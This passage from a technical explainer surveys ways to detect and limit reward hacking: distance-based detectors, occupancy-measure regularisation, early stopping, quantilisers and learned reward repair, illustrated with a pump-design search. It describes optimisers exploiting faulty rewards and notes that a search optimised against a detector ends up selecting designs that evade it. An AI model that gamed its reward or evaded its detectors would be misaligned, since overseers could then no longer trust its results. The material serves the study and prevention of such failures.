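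| Faulty reward | Average distance (Jensen–Shannon) | Average distance (Hellinger) | Range of distance (Hellinger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weight | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, narrow scope | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, wrong metric | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weight | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, wrong metric | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

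Every detector fell below 60 per cent on at least one fault, and nobody choosing a detector would know in advance which fault to expect. The figures are also rough, because each row covers only 10 to 23 policies. The first row has 7 problematic and 3 acceptable policies, which makes 21 pairs, so changing the order of one pair moves the result by almost 5 points.

In *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) compared policies by how often each one visits each situation. They argued that comparing actions instead can miss dangerous differences. For example, a car on a cliff road needs only one sharp turn to go over the edge. That turn barely changes the car's overall pattern of actions, but it puts the car in a place that a safe driver never reaches.

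| Simulation | AUROC, comparing situations visited | AUROC, comparing actions |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Insulin | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| COVID | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | 1.00 | 0.89 |

These scores don't measure progress since Polynomaly, because Laidlaw and colleagues classified stages of their own training runs. Those cases were probably easier, since comparing actions also scored 0.98 on traffic in their experiment. The evidence that comparing situations works better than comparing actions is more convincing, because both methods were tested on the same cases.

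Later detectors cover a wider range of behaviour. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) combines several specialised detectors and reports an F1 score of 80.0 per cent, 10.4 to 14.7 points above established anomaly detectors. The F1 score balances missed cases against false alarms. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) looks for outliers, as Pan and colleagues did, and gives a language model a group of attempts to compare.

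*RH-Detect* (2026) tested six language models as detectors. The best three had an AUROC of about 0.96, though according to the paper, pooling examples from several sources can inflate this figure. The weakest, GPT-5 Nano, scored 0.817 and flagged 35 per cent of the cases that contained no hack. If 10 of 1,000 attempts were hacks, that error rate would produce about 350 false alarms.

The larger difficulty for the pump team is that distance from trusted designs measures how unusual a pump is, so a detector would flag the strong alloy wall along with the cracking one. The detector is therefore better for choosing which pumps an engineer examines than for rejecting pumps automatically. Pan and colleagues warn that if the detector's score were added to the merit function, the search would be optimizing against the detector, which would then have to catch designs selected to evade it.

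### Stopping early or staying close

Since merit and true value often rise together at first, one way to limit the damage is to stop before they part. Another is to subtract a penalty for moving away from a trusted design:

$$M' = M - \lambda \times (\text{distance from the trusted design}).$$

Laidlaw and colleagues compared these approaches in three of Pan and colleagues' simulations. In the insulin simulation, the true reward is the patient's health and the faulty reward is the cost of treatment, the reverse of the case described earlier. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, and values closer to zero are better.

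| Training method | Traffic (thousands) | Insulin (thousands) | COVID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy, no further training | −2.28 | −72.6 | −12.26 |
| Faulty reward, no limit | −57.38 | −599.0 | −29.57 |
| Faulty reward, stopped at the best moment | −2.24 | −78.3 | −9.18 |
| Faulty reward, staying close in actions | −1.33 | −73.4 | −12.20 |
| Faulty reward, staying close in situations and actions | −1.25 | −48.9 | −11.73 |
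| True reward | −0.93 | −43.4 | −2.65 |

Both limits prevented the disasters in the second row. Staying close to the trusted policy in situations and actions also achieved 76 per cent of the possible improvement over it in traffic and 81 per cent for insulin, but only 6 per cent for COVID. The best COVID policy presumably behaves very differently from the trusted one, so a search that stays close can't reach it. Early stopping did better for COVID, although its results varied widely between runs.

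These results are best cases, because Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the stopping point and the closeness weight $\lambda$. A real team has to stop when a held-back metric stops improving. To choose the weight, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest increasing $\lambda$ in steps and picking the value at which the distance drops most sharply. In the traffic and COVID tasks, this worked almost as well as the best weight. In the insulin task, the result fell from −48.9 to −181.7, much worse than the trusted policy.

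A later version of the work bases the weight on a definition of a correlated proxy. A proxy is correlated with the true reward if the two have a positive correlation $r$ over the situations that the trusted policy visits, though they may differ without limit elsewhere. The recommended weight is $\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the proxy in those situations. The weight is 0.44$\sigma$ for a correlation of 0.9 and 0.87$\sigma$ for a correlation of 0.5, so the search stays closer to the trusted policy when the proxy is poorer. The team still has to estimate $r$ without knowing the true reward.

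Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead maximise the result under the worst true reward that fits the assumed correlation. They report better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method in five environments, which is partly to be expected because their method maximises the worst case. They also report higher and steadier average results over a large range of correlations. Their guarantee covers only policies that stay within situations the trusted policy sometimes visits.

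Sometimes no closeness weight ranks the better design first. Suppose a thin-walled pump and a truly better pump are equally far from design A, and the thin-walled one has the higher merit. Both get the same penalty, so the thin-walled pump scores higher at every weight. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports that in many of its small grid worlds, no weight ranked a policy trained on the true reward above both the safe policy and the one that hacked its reward.

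The walking-frame search used a simpler form of closeness. Narayanan constrained the search because the predictor is less reliable for frames unlike those it was trained on. The search therefore could not return any excellent frame outside those constraints.

### Choosing from the better designs

Taylor (2016), in *Quantilizers*, proposed a quantiliser, which ranks designs by merit and picks one at random from the best fraction $q$ instead of always taking the top one. The designs come from a reasonably safe source, such as those that engineers normally draw. If a kind of design makes up a share $p$ of that source, the chance of picking it is at most $p/q$, however high its merit.

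Suppose engineers have 1,000 pump designs, and 2 of them have the highest merits because of a fault in the simulation. For the other 998, merit matches true quality, which follows a bell curve.

| Method (invented pumps) | Chance of picking an exploit | Average quality of a sound pick, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Highest merit | 100% | None picked |
| Random pick from the top 1% | 20% | 2.7 |
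| Random pick from the top 10% | 2% | 1.8 |
| Random pick from the top half | 0.4% | 0.8 |
| Random pick from all | 0.2% | 0 |

Sampling from the top 10 per cent instead of the top 1 per cent makes an exploit ten times less likely but lowers quality by 0.9 standard deviations. The protection depends on where the designs come from. If a program generated the 1,000 pumps from random dimensions and half had walls that would crack, sampling from the top would offer little protection. The protection also disappears if the team draws a hundred times and keeps the pump with the highest merit.

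A team can also have the search return several designs from the Pareto front and let people choose among them. Narayanan's search returned a 5.13-pound frame that was over 30 per cent lighter than the original, but its safety factor was not much better. Narayanan preferred a 5.85-pound frame that was much stronger and more stable. If the search had used a single merit function, Narayanan might not have had both frames to choose from.

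Testing several designs costs more, and the team can only pick the best of the designs it is given. If the front is based on flow, noise and mass, every pump on it could have a thin wall, and A would not be on it. The team should therefore ask for pumps that differ in construction and include some from just behind the front.

### Finding the part to repair

When the top-scoring pump fails, the team should measure it again before changing the formula, because the simulation may be wrong. If the metrics are right, comparing that pump with one the team prefers is usually enough to find the fault in the formula.

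| What the team finds | Fault |
|---|---|
| The winner breaks a listed threshold, and a different weight would put the preferred pump first | Weight |
| The winner breaks a listed threshold, and no weights would put the preferred pump first | Combining rule |
| The winner meets every listed threshold, but nobody would use it | Missing metric |

The team should repair only that part, add the failed pump to its list of known designs and rank the whole list again before restarting the search. One repair can make another necessary. For example, after adding the wall threshold, the team needed a larger penalty weight.

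*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) automates this loop for reinforcement learning. The method trains a program on the faulty reward, and people compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy. A neural network then learns a correction to add to the reward, and the cycle repeats. The method discourages changes where the original reward matched people's preferences. Where it did not, the method is biased towards lowering the reward for the bad behaviour rather than raising it for the good.

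By the end of training, the correction matched or beat every alternative tested in Pan and colleagues' traffic, COVID and insulin simulations and a tomato-watering grid world, even when the reference policy was random. The comparisons came from the true reward instead of from people, and each result averages only three training runs. The correction also doesn't identify which part of the specification was wrong, so engineers learn less from it than from a diagnosis.

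Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then trained programs for longer on the repaired rewards. The traffic and COVID results stayed the same or improved, but the insulin results eventually got worse. A team that runs its search for longer after a successful repair should test the new designs as thoroughly as the old ones.
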